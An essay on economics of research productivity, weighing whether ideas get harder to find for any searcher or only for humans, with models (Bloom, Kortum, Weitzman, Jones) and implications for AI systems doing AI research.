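# Do Ideas Get Harder to Find for AI Researchers, or Only for Human Ones?

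## What falling research productivity means and how it is measured

Research productivity is the proportional rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it. If a thousand people once improved a technology by 10% a year, and it now takes ten thousand people to get the same 10%, research productivity has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Economists have reported such falls in computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. They disagree about the cause, and some doubt that it has much to do with ideas.

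Computer chips are the standard example of falling research productivity. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's Law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that a doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Research productivity may be falling because the remaining ideas are intrinsically harder to find, whoever searches. On this depletion reading, the engineers of the 1970s took the easy improvements and left the hard ones. On the human-limits reading, productivity falls because people need years of training before they can add anything to a mature field, and each of them knows a shrinking share of it. The choice between these explanations made little practical difference while every researcher was human, but it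 matters a great deal for AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research. They would face the same decline as people if ideas are getting harder for any searcher to find, but might escape much of it if human limits are to blame.

### Counting ideas and researchers

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) start from the accounting identity that a technology's growth rate equals research productivity times the number of researchers. Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and measuring each of these involves choices.

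Nobody knows what counts as one idea, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as whatever raises the technology by a fixed percentage. Under this definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. The paper calls the definition convenient and grants that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

They divide R&D spending by the average wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, instead of counting heads. A weaker researcher on lower pay therefore counts as less than one. They also convert spending on laboratories and machines into researchers at that wage. So if experiments get more expensive, research productivity falls on this measure even when people are as capable and ideas as plentiful as before. More expensive experiments are a possible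 third cause of the decline, separate from depletion and human limits.

For Moore's Law, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Weighting each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers the factor to 8, while a broader count of spending raises it to 26.

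The table below includes three cases besides chips. The crop figures come from the study as reported by Chicago Booth and the magazine Asterisk, and the drug figures come from the study as quoted in Conversable Economist's blog post *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020). For the economy as a whole, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

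| Case | Progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | steady, about 35% a year | up 18 times | down 18 times |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | steady, about 1.5% a year | up almost 24 times (corn, soybeans), 6 to 10 times (cotton, wheat) | down about 5% a year |
| New drugs approved in the US, to 2014 | little or no trend | up 9 times | down 5 times, after a low of 11 times in 2007 |
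| US economy, 1930s–2000s | TFP growth somewhat slower | up 23 times | down 41 times |

Economy-wide figures could mislead because a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so that effort per product stays flat. Bloom and colleagues did case studies for this reason. But case studies could also mislead, since progress might slow in every field while new fields (steam, then electricity, then semiconductors) keep taking over, so they kept the economy-wide figures as well. Research productivity falls at both levels, and also in more than 85% of the individual firms they examined.

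Research productivity is falling outside the United States too, at very different speeds. In a sample of listed Chinese firms in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, the effective number of researchers grew by 21.9% a year between 2001 and 2019, while research productivity fell by 23.8% a year, halving about every three years. The American figure halves about every 13 years. Chinese and American firms have access to much the same science, so a gap this wide suggests that measured productivity depends on a good deal besides how hard ideas are to find. Two obvious possible explanations are that Chinese firms ran out of easy ways to catch up and that their R&D budgets grew very rapidly.

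### The idea production equation

To go further one needs an equation with separate terms for the things that might be changing. The usual one is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the amount by which A grows per unit of time. (A constant in front would set the units; it changes nothing that follows.) Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional rate of progress:

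(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast proportional progress gets harder as A rises. At β = 0 it gets no harder, and a fixed number of researchers can raise A by the same percentage every year. Paul Romer built this assumption into his 1990 growth model, and Bloom and colleagues set out to test it. At β = 1 a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed amount to A each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

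The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 for their main results and repeat the analysis with λ = 3/4. The decline in research productivity they find is smaller with the lower value, but it remains.

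The ratio of the two exponents turns out to matter most. Suppose A grows at a steady percentage while effort rises. Then E^λ and A^β must be rising by the same factor. Each time effort doubles, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, and for A^β to match it, A has to rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β). That is λ/β doublings. So

r = λ/β

where r, the returns to research effort, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles in step with yearly effort, so it doesn't matter which one is used.)

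In a field that has grown steadily, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, that is 35% a year divided by 6.8% a year, or about 5. For crops, yields grew 1.5% a year while effort grew roughly 4.5% to 8% a year, which gives an r of 0.2 to 0.3. Research productivity fell by roughly a factor of ten or twenty in both fields, but returns were much higher for chips because chip density doubled more than 20 times over the period, while crop yields doubled about once. Research productivity can therefore fall sharply in a field where returns to research are high.

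### When the researchers are themselves the technology

Better algorithms can increase the number of AI researchers, whereas better chips do not increase the number of chip engineers. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of raising A, on a fixed stock of computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too.

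What happens next depends on r. The next doubling of A is harder by a factor of 2^β, and the doubled workforce makes progress faster by a factor of 2^λ. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months:

| β | r | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, … |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, … |
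| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, … |

Above r = 1, progress accelerates. In the first row, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months, so the equation has to break down before then. At r = 1, progress is steadily exponential. Below 1, it continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless somebody adds computers. The example is crude, mainly because it lets AI researchers make discoveries without using any computing power on experiments. But it shows why people care whether r for AI software is above or below 1, which we can't learn from data on chips or corn.

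### Two causes inside one exponent

So far E has been effort as an accountant would count it, in researchers or in money. Now suppose that a researcher of given pay and talent achieves less as the field advances, because of the burden of knowledge: the growing amount a person must learn before adding something new. Let each person's effective effort shrink as A^(−θ). If θ (theta) is 0, people cope equally well however advanced the field is; the larger θ, the faster they fall behind. Write β_d for the part of the difficulty that comes from depletion alone. Substituting the shrunken effort into the equation gives

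dA/dt = A^(1−β_d) × (E × A^(−θ))^λ = A^(1−(β_d + λθ)) × E^λ

This has exactly the form of the original equation, with

measured β = β_d + λθ

The history of A and E is enough to estimate the sum β_d + θ, but not each term separately. If λ = 1 and the measured β is 2, depletion could account for all of it (β_d = 2 and θ = 0) or only part of it (β_d = 0.5 and θ = 1.5). Both cases would produce identical histories of technology and researcher numbers.

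The two worlds give different results for a searcher whose θ is 0. In the world of pure depletion, r stays at 0.5 (the bottom row of the table), while in the other it jumps from 0.5 to 2 (the top row). Whether AI research could speed itself up may therefore depend entirely on a split that can't be measured with the usual data, even with longer series or more careful counts of researchers. If each test of an idea also gets more expensive as A rises, the problem gets worse because the same sum gains another term.

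Progress on the split requires other kinds of evidence. One is direct data on researchers, such as how old inventors are when they first patent and how large their teams have become. Bloom and colleagues describe this literature as complementary to their own work. Another would come from comparing different kinds of searchers on the same problems.

### Is the decline real?

All of this assumes that research productivity has declined. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) challenge that premise most thoroughly, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They first object to how Bloom et al. define an idea. If each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the yearly increase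 in transistors per chip grew more than a millionfold. They also object that Bloom et al. use inconsistent units, measuring medical progress in years of life saved, a linear unit, but crop yields in percentages, although yields have also grown linearly.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, raises the same doubt by asking why proportional growth should be the benchmark.

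The four economists replied in an appendix to the essay that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose exponential growth because rising living standards depend on it. They added that their case is stronger if a field needs exponentially growing research to produce only linear growth.

The reply seems right on this point, and the disagreement appears smaller than it sounds. In the equation with λ = 1, the percentage gain per researcher varies as A^(−β) and the absolute gain per researcher as A^(1−β). For any β between 0 and 1, the first falls and the second rises as A grows. Chips have a β of about 0.2, so "18 times harder" and "64,000 times easier" describe the same curve, the first in percentage terms and the second in absolute terms. Percentage gains are the natural measure for AI that improves AI, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

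The complaint about TFP is harder to answer. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, but Guzey and colleagues point out that over the same years the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its real income per person had doubled. Recessions, regulation and badly allocated capital all affect TFP, and it barely counts free products such as Wikipedia. The 41-fold fall for the US economy is therefore much weaker evidence about research than the 18-fold fall for chips.

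The critics also dispute the figure of 18. They start from the study's narrow estimate of 8, halve it on the assumption that semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes, divide by 4 for talent lost to software firms, and halve it again for the sluggishness of ageing companies. The result implies that chip ideas are easier to find than in 1971. The critics say they don't believe this, and offer it to show how fragile the estimate is. Bloom and his co-authors replied by asking whether anyone really thinks that the number of equally able researchers working on Moore's Law was the same in 1975 and 2005. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether research productivity fell. It gives less support to the claim that productivity fell because ideas got harder to find, since lost talent and sluggish firms concern the people and organisations doing the research.

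Tabarrok, in *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, accepts the data but questions whether they show that ideas are getting harder to find. He uses the analogy of a car that burns more and more fuel for the same acceleration. The engine may have inherent diminishing returns, but the car may also be climbing a hill or need repairs. His version of the model has three exponents, one on researchers, one on the stock of ideas (β), and one for how strongly ideas raise output (σ). Infinitely many combinations of the three fit the same history. Bloom and his co-authors fix the other two at 1 and attribute the whole divergence between research effort and growth to β, which they estimate at around 3 for the US economy.

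Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to separate the steps by using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They matched US patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021, then asked whether research still produces patents and whether patents still go with growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose. When a firm raised its R&D by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% early in the period and by 0.48% at the end. The relation between a firm's patent growth and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The part of firms' growth that their own patents do not predict declined.

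A December 2025 essay in Asterisk, based on the first version of that paper, concludes that markets are at fault. It reports that the number of breakthrough patents (those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones) per R&D dollar has tripled since 1977, while the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen. It also cites work finding that less productive firms have gained market share over more productive ones. The essay does not explain why markets would have become worse at rewarding innovation.

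The main weakness is the use of patents to measure ideas. Fort and colleagues concede that patents cover only a subset of ideas, and that unpatented ideas could be more important and increasingly scarce. Firms may also patent defensively to deter competitors, a caveat that Conversable Economist raises. The steady link between patents and growth somewhat eases both concerns.

New patents per dollar measures the absolute gain per unit of effort, which varies as A^(1−β) and rises whenever β is below 1. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β of 3 in the search for ideas, but not against a β of 0.5. The claim that "growth is getting harder to find, not ideas" is stronger than the patent counts can support. The result is still striking, because if β for ideas is below 1 while the economy-wide data imply 3, most of the difference arises in turning ideas into output.

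The Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, relates the dispute to AI. A large supply of AI researchers is the remedy if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint on productivity growth, but it might do far less for the economy if the constraint is elsewhere. For algorithmic efficiency, however, a developer can measure progress without waiting for the market, by training a model and comparing the computing power it took with what the same performance required a year earlier. For AI software, β therefore mostly excludes the part of the decline that Fort and her co-authors locate after the idea stage. It reflects the difficulty of the search, the resources needed for tests and the limits of whoever is searching.

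## The case that good ideas run out for any searcher

Research productivity could fall even if people had no trouble with advanced fields and experiments never got more expensive, because the search for ideas could itself get harder. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, worked out a precise version of this argument to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

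### Drawing from a fixed pool

Kortum treats research as a series of random draws. A researcher has ideas at a steady average rate, and each idea is a technique for making some product. The technique's quality is a draw from a fixed probability distribution. Producers use a new technique only if it is better than the best one found so far.

For a single product, the first idea is always the best so far, and the second has a 1-in-2 chance of beating it. The hundredth has a 1-in-100 chance of being the best yet, because each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. These odds hold whatever the distribution of idea quality. The expected number of improvements after K attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is roughly the natural logarithm of K plus 0.58. On average, the first thousand attempts produce about 7.5 improvements, and the second thousand about 0.7.

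A steady flow of improvements thus requires an exponentially growing number of attempts. In the working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, Kortum (1994) argues that this fits the US data, in which domestic patent applications had shown little trend since the 1920s even though industry had come to employ far more researchers.

Improvements get harder to find only because the best technique found so far keeps getting better, which leaves fewer techniques in the pool that can beat it. "Depletion" is a slightly misleading word for this, since good techniques are as common in the pool at the end as at the start.

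How much an improvement is worth depends on how quickly very good techniques become rare in the upper tail of the distribution. With an exponential tail, the share of techniques better than x falls by the same factor every time x rises by one unit. With a Pareto tail of shape α, the share is proportional to x^(−α), so it falls by the same factor every time x doubles. At α = 2, doubling x cuts the share to a quarter.

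| Attempts so far | Chance that the next one is an improvement | Expected best, exponential tail | Expected best, Pareto tail (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 9.8 | 177 |

With the exponential tail, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 2.3 units to the expected best, a gain of 77% the first time, 44% the second and 31% the third. With the Pareto tail, each tenfold increase multiplies the expected best by the same factor, 10^(1/α), which is 3.2 here. If the number of attempts grows exponentially, the exponential tail therefore gives ever slower percentage growth, while the Pareto tail gives steady growth. Kortum shows that, in his setup, only a Pareto tail can produce this steady growth.

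The Pareto case leads directly to the idea production equation. After K attempts, the next one succeeds with a chance of about 1/K. A success raises the logarithm of A by 1/α on average, however high A already is. The average proportional gain per attempt is therefore 1/(αK). A grows as K^(1/α), so K grows as A^α, and with E attempts a year the result is

(dA/dt) / A = E / (α × A^α)

The 1/α in front only sets the units. β equals α. λ equals 1 because ten people who make one draw each do as well as one person who makes ten. Returns to research effort, r, are therefore 1/α.

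This derivation doesn't depend on who draws the ideas. K counts everybody's attempts, so a machine that takes over after a thousand human attempts faces the odds of the thousand-and-first. Better judgement would help it only to a limited extent. If it could reject the worst nine ideas out of ten with no extra effort, each of its attempts would be worth ten ordinary ones. In the long run, that would make A higher by a factor of 10^(1/α) but leave β unchanged.

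The model has trouble fitting actual technologies, however. Chips have an r of about 5, which would require α = 0.2. At that value, an 18-fold increase in research would yield only about three improvements, and half of all improvements would raise chip density at least 32-fold, whereas under Moore's Law density doubled steadily.

A version with many parts fits the history of chips better. Suppose a chip depends on 50 separate techniques whose gains multiply, each with α = 10. Each part then has an r of only 0.1, but the chip as a whole has an r of 5, and its progress comes from roughly 150 improvements, half of them smaller than about 7%. A fixed pool is therefore compatible with the history of chips, but this requires an extra assumption about how the parts fit together. A technology can also have high returns to research while every one of its parts is nearly exhausted.

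Kortum's model doesn't fit the whole economy very well either. He notes that econometric estimates of 1/α are generally below 0.1. When he used a value in line with these estimates, the model implied a realistic amount of research, but this research explained only 10–20% of productivity growth.

For simplicity, he says, he also left out any benefit that one discovery has for the next. Successful research could produce general knowledge that shifts the whole distribution of undiscovered techniques upwards. The main question about his model is how much this matters, and other economists have approached it by asking what new ideas consist of.

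### When new ideas consist of old ones

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to the way an agricultural station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each new idea combines old ideas and can itself be combined with others, so the number of possible combinations grows with every success.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs produce a new idea, testing them all gives 49. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which give 61 more. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then speeds up sharply, with 1.6 million untested pairs in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

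At that point, researchers can't test every possible idea. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American GDP of 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests a year. Progress then depends on how many ideas people can afford to test. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since there is no shortage of potential ideas.

Research productivity falls in this world too. If A is the number of useful ideas and 1% of pairs always work, a fixed budget adds a fixed number of ideas each year, so β = 1 and (with λ = 1) r = 1. But the billionth pair is as likely to work as the first, so a measured β of 1 doesn't prove that good ideas are running out. The essay suggests that the share of pairs that work could fall, because ideas that are already large combinations are harder to combine, or rise, because tools such as AI help to pick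 out promising pairs.

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) combines Weitzman's model, in which new ideas are combinations of existing ones, with Kortum's, in which research is a series of random draws. Jones imagines a cookbook in which each recipe either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. The quality of each recipe is a draw from a fixed distribution. Most are bad, such as chicken ice cream, an example reportedly from the economist George Akerlof.

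With an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, so quality is proportional to N. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, with an expected best of 14 units, and forty give about a trillion, with an expected best of 28. Exponential growth in ingredients therefore produces exponential growth in technology without the need for a Pareto tail.

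This balance doesn't hold for every distribution. With a normal distribution, technology grows at half the rate of the ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, growth explodes. With the very thin-tailed Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, technology improves only by a fixed amount per year. Nobody knows which of these distributions describes real technologies.

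Jones argues that the distribution can stay fixed even though nobody could have invented the smartphone in 1850, because a new idea can itself be an ingredient in later ones. Telephones, radio and semiconductors had to come before the smartphone because the smartphone contains them.

In Jones's model, growth is limited by the number of ingredients researchers can evaluate. Jones generously assumes that evaluating an ingredient reveals, without further work, the quality of every recipe that combines it with earlier ones. The forty-first ingredient thus reveals the quality of another trillion recipes. The essay on psychohistory points out that if researchers had to spend resources testing each recipe, progress would slow, because the number of trials required would grow faster than any plausible research budget. It compares Jones's assumption to Henri Poincaré's account of mathematical creation,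 in which barren combinations never enter the inventor's mind.

For AI researchers, the crux seems to be whether they can judge a recipe without cooking it. A searcher who can judge a trillion recipes this way can make steady progress in the same space of ideas where one who has to cook each of them makes very little. In both recombination models, the space is practically unlimited but the capacity to process it runs short, which counts against the simplest depletion reading. Speed alone would help little, because a machine that cooked a million times as many recipes as people do would get through the combinations of only 20 more ingredients. Trying every combination becomes impossible with far fewer ideas than exist in practice. The essay notes that 266 ideas already allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent office sorts technologies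 into more than 150,000 subclasses. An AI researcher would need much better judgement about which combinations to skip, and would have to keep improving it as the space grew.

Some evidence suggests that Jones's model is closer to the truth than Kortum's. In Kortum's model, successful ideas are large and arrive at a constant rate, while in Jones's they are small, and the number found each year must rise exponentially to keep growth steady. Jones reports that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially. Kortum saw a flat trend partly because he counted only inventions patented first in the US and his data ended around 1990. He also relied on a fall in patents per unit of R&D, but the later census data that Fort and colleagues matched to patents show a rise.

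Combinations also seem to matter more than they used to. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that about half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three-quarters have done so in recent decades. All this evidence favours Jones over Kortum, subject to the usual doubts about patents, but it doesn't help much in judging whether research effort depends on the number of ingredients or the number of recipes.

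### Innovation as mining

The best-known informal argument for depletion comes from Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?* he starts from the fact that the most celebrated artists and scientists come disproportionately from long ago, although the world now has far more people and far more of them are educated. He considers whether people in the past were better at innovation, whether critics overrate the past, or whether innovation is like mining, where miners take the accessible ore first. He favours the last explanation.

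Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, takes the view that ideas get harder to find "because that's just how it is". He therefore expects stagnation by default, and thinks additional innovators would help more than reforms to culture and institutions. He doubts that a clone of Shakespeare would achieve Shakespeare's stature today, and guesses that the clone would at best have a career like the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin's.

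Art is a useful case because some common explanations for the slowdown in science don't apply to it. Composers and novelists don't need laboratories or doctorates. If art has slowed down in the same way as science, costly experiments and long training can't fully explain the slowdown.

But the only measure of output in art is critical opinion, and in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky thinks he undersold the explanation that critics are biased towards the past. This is a serious concession because his case for mining rests on comparing the three explanations. Artists also get credit for being first, so someone who wrote exactly like Beethoven today would get little credit, however good the music, while a better crop variety doesn't have that problem.

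The Shakespeare thought experiment comes closer to isolating depletion, because it keeps the talent fixed and changes only the date. But the clone would have four more centuries of literature to absorb before he could write anything new, so if he disappoints, either depletion or the burden of knowledge could explain it. Karnofsky's argument makes a good case that a decline need not mean our culture has gone wrong, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

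He lists advanced AI as one of the few things that could offset the depletion of good ideas, and thinks it could cause an explosion in innovation. In his view, ideas get harder for everybody to find, and the remedy is many more searchers.

### New fields and new tools

One objection to depletion is that people move on to new areas. Crawford argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that some areas of innovation may slow down, but history suggests we will keep discovering new ones.

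The economy-wide figures of Bloom and colleagues test whether new fields make up for exhausted ones. If they fully did, a constant number of researchers could sustain steady economic growth, and research productivity would not have fallen 41-fold. The 1990s are a partial exception, because research productivity rose slightly while information technology was spreading. New fields may therefore have helped, but not enough to stop the decline. The test can't settle the matter, though, because it shares the weaknesses of total factor productivity as a measure.

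Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, give the objection a form that is harder to refute. In their model, established firms improve existing products until they run out of ideas, and new firms then introduce products with new room for improvement. For example, engineers refined film cameras until little was left to gain, and digital cameras then gave them sensors, image processing and software to improve. Research productivity falls both within products and in the economy as a whole, yet growth stays constant, so the 41-fold fall is not evidence against the model. In the version calibrated to US data, ending population growth of 1% a year lowers long-run growth in income per person only from 2% to 1.78%.

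The result depends heavily on Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a new product's initial quality is proportional to the average quality of existing products. They acknowledge that if new products started at a fixed quality instead, the gains in quality would eventually stall. So the model shows that new fields can sustain growth if enough knowledge carries over from old ones, but it assumes that enough does.

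Even if the assumption is right, good ideas can still run out within each field. In the model, a product runs out of improvements at a random moment, no matter who is working on it. AI researchers would benefit from new fields, as people do, but they would also run out of ways to improve film cameras, as people did.

New tools, however, can reopen old fields. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) mention microscopes and X-ray crystallography as past examples, and regard AI as another such tool. They cite Atomwise, a deep-learning system that predicts which of a vast number of possible molecules might make safe and effective drugs. The system makes good molecules easier to find without adding to the number that are possible.

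Their model has a parameter, which they call fishing-out or complexity, for how strongly discoveries rise with the number of possible combinations. They think it depends on what is physically possible, how easy the useful combinations are to find, and which path research has taken so far. AI can't change the first, but it could help with the other two. So the parameter partly reflects the searcher's abilities, even though it is meant to capture depletion separately from the burden of knowledge.

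In Kortum's terms, a tool that cuts the resources needed for each attempt to a tenth gives ten times as many draws for the same resources. This moves the field along the curve once, after which ideas keep getting harder to find as before, with β unchanged. A single tool therefore can't offset depletion for long, but a steady stream of better tools could.

Human researchers have had a steady stream of better tools. Chip engineers in 2014 worked on vastly better computers than those of 1971, yet research productivity in chips still fell 18-fold. The β that economists measure already reflects the help of the tools that arrived along the way. To stop the decline in future, tools would have to improve faster than they did in the past or help in a way that earlier tools didn't. AI could conceivably do either. The historical record can't rule this out, but it does suggest that the prospect of better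 tools is not enough by itself to expect the decline to stop.

### What depletion predicts for AI researchers

If depletion explains all of the measured β, AI researchers face the same β as people, though they can move along the curve faster. Take a Pareto tail with α = 2 and a field in which people have made 1,000 attempts. Doubling A then takes four times as many attempts in total, so 3,000 more. People making 1,000 attempts a year would need three years, and AI researchers making 100,000 a year would need about 11 days.

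| Doubling of A | Further attempts needed | Time for people | Time for AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3 years | 11 days |
| Second | 12,000 | 12 years | 44 days |
| Third | 48,000 | 48 years | 175 days |
| Fourth | 192,000 | 192 years | 1.9 years |
| Fifth | 768,000 | 768 years | 7.7 years |

The hundredfold speed-up makes progress very fast at first, but by the fifth doubling, AI researchers take longer than people took for the first doubling. An observer would see a burst of progress, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

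With a fixed number of AI researchers, each doubling of A takes four times as long as the last. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers grows along with A, and each doubling takes only twice as long as the last. When α is below 1, r is above 1 and the doublings get shorter, even though each one needs more attempts. Depletion is therefore compatible with explosive progress, provided that AI researchers get the same r as people would.

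The depletion reading makes testable predictions. In a mature field, an AI researcher should have a low success rate from its first day, since it starts where people stopped. Given the same number of attempts, it should do about as well as capable people would from the same starting point. This comparison assumes that both draw from the same pool of ideas in the same way, although what is easy to find may depend on the searcher. On a new problem, the AI's improvements should also come more slowly over time, with about as many between its tenth and hundredth attempts as between its hundredth and thousandth.

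Shrinking gains alone would be weak evidence that a field is running out of good ideas, because any search shows them as it nears the best possible solution to a particular problem, even if the field has many good ideas left. The handover from human to AI researchers is more informative. On a plot of the field's progress against the total number of attempts, the curve should continue through the handover without a bend if good ideas are running out for any searcher, but turn upwards if human limits had been holding the field back.

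## The case that human limits make ideas harder to reach

Human limits could slow a field even if good ideas never became scarce. Every chemist starts with no knowledge of the subject, and a chemist today has to learn far more than one in 1850 did before she can add to it. Albert Einstein complained in 1932 that knowledge kept deepening while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited".

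Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, modeled this problem and compared the model with inventors' patent records. (Charles Jones, who devised the cookbook model, is a different economist.) The paper's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Probably only one person in the world did, the engineer Federico Faggin, so the invention took a team.

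### How knowledge weighs on newcomers

Jones pictures the knowledge behind an area such as aircraft or drugs as a circle. The points around it are different kinds of knowledge, which for aircraft include fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. The depth of the circle, D, is how much there is to learn about each kind. A newcomer picks a place on the circle and decides how wide an arc to master. If the arc covers a share b of the circle, she has to learn b × D.

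A researcher who masters a wider arc has more ideas, because she has more pieces of knowledge to combine, but her training costs more. In the simplified version of the model in Jones's 2022 lecture, *Human Capital and Innovation*, people balance the two by spending a fixed share of their lifetime income on training. Incomes rise in line with the level of technology, A, so spending on training does too.

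Suppose the depth of knowledge, D, grows as A^d. Training grows only as A, so the arc a newcomer can learn changes as A/A^d, which is A^(−(d−1)). If d is above 1, each generation trains more than the last and still covers less of the field.

Suppose also that the number of ideas a person has is proportional to b^s, where s measures how strongly breadth increases the number of ideas. With d = 2 and s = 0.5, each doubling of A quadruples the amount there is to learn. People invest twice as much in training, and each of them covers half as much of the circle. Putting an idea into practice takes knowledge from the whole circle, so teams double in size. Each person also has about 29% fewer ideas because their knowledge is narrower.

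Ideas per person therefore change as A^(−s(d−1)), and

measured β = β_d + s(d − 1)

where β_d is the part that comes from depletion. In the example, the burden of knowledge adds 0.5 to β. Jones points out in the lecture that the possibilities for new ideas can be rich and growth can still require ever more researchers, because each of them sees a shrinking share of the possibilities. In the terms used here, β_d could be zero and research productivity would still fall.

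The harm in this model comes entirely from the narrower view of the person who has the idea. Jones assumes that teams cost nothing to form or run, and that training is an expense but takes no time. A fuller version of the model also counts the years spent training.

### Inventors' careers

The evidence in the 2008 paper comes mainly from 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't give inventors' birth dates, so Jones looked up 224,152 inventors by name and zip code on a public website and found a unique match for 56,281 of them. He measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone switched technological fields between consecutive patents.

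| Measure | Change over time | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | up 0.66 years per decade | about 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches fields | down about 6% per decade | lower where patents build on more earlier patents |
| Inventors per patent | from 1.73 to 2.33, 1975–1999 | from 1.41 (amusement devices) to 2.91 (drugs) |

Teams grew in all 36 fields, solo inventors switched fields less often in 34 of them, and age at first patent rose in 29. Jones's figures for age are the least reliable, because the inventors he could match aren't a random sample. Inventor records also begin only in 1975, so he counted only people who first appeared after 1985, between the ages of 25 and 35, to avoid mistaking later patents for first ones. The age limit may hide part of the trend, because it excludes anyone who now starts at 36.

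Larger teams and narrower expertise can also result from cheaper travel and communication, which let people specialise more and rely on each other more. That should raise research productivity. The rising age at first patent is therefore important evidence despite its flaws, because cheaper communication doesn't explain why inventors would start later.

Jones measured how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents that those cite, and so on. As expected, patents with more knowledge behind them come from larger teams. Surprisingly, though, people get their first patent at about 29 whether they work on X-rays or furniture, and one standard deviation more of underlying knowledge delays it by at most 0.1 years.

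Inventors start at about the same age across fields, though they should start later in fields that take longer to learn. Jones's explanation is that people choose their field as well as how long they train. Fewer people enter a field that demands a lot of learning, so those who do face less competition, and incomes even out across fields. With equal incomes, it makes sense to invest equally in training, so inventors in deeper fields specialize more narrowly instead of training longer. A simpler explanation is that university degrees take about as long in every subject. It's also unclear how strongly the uniform age supports the model. The working paper (Jones 2005) presents it as a prediction that the data confirmed, while the 2008 version starts from it as a surprising fact and offers the model to explain it.

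### Age, mathematics and changing fields

In his 2022 lecture, Jones finds a similar age pattern among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors. He compares the ages at which they made their best-known contributions before 1935, between 1935 and 1965, and after 1965, and finds that the peak has moved to later ages. Part of the shift could reflect an older population, so he also estimates how innovative people are at each age, separately from how many people are that age. He concludes that breakthroughs by very young people have become less common.

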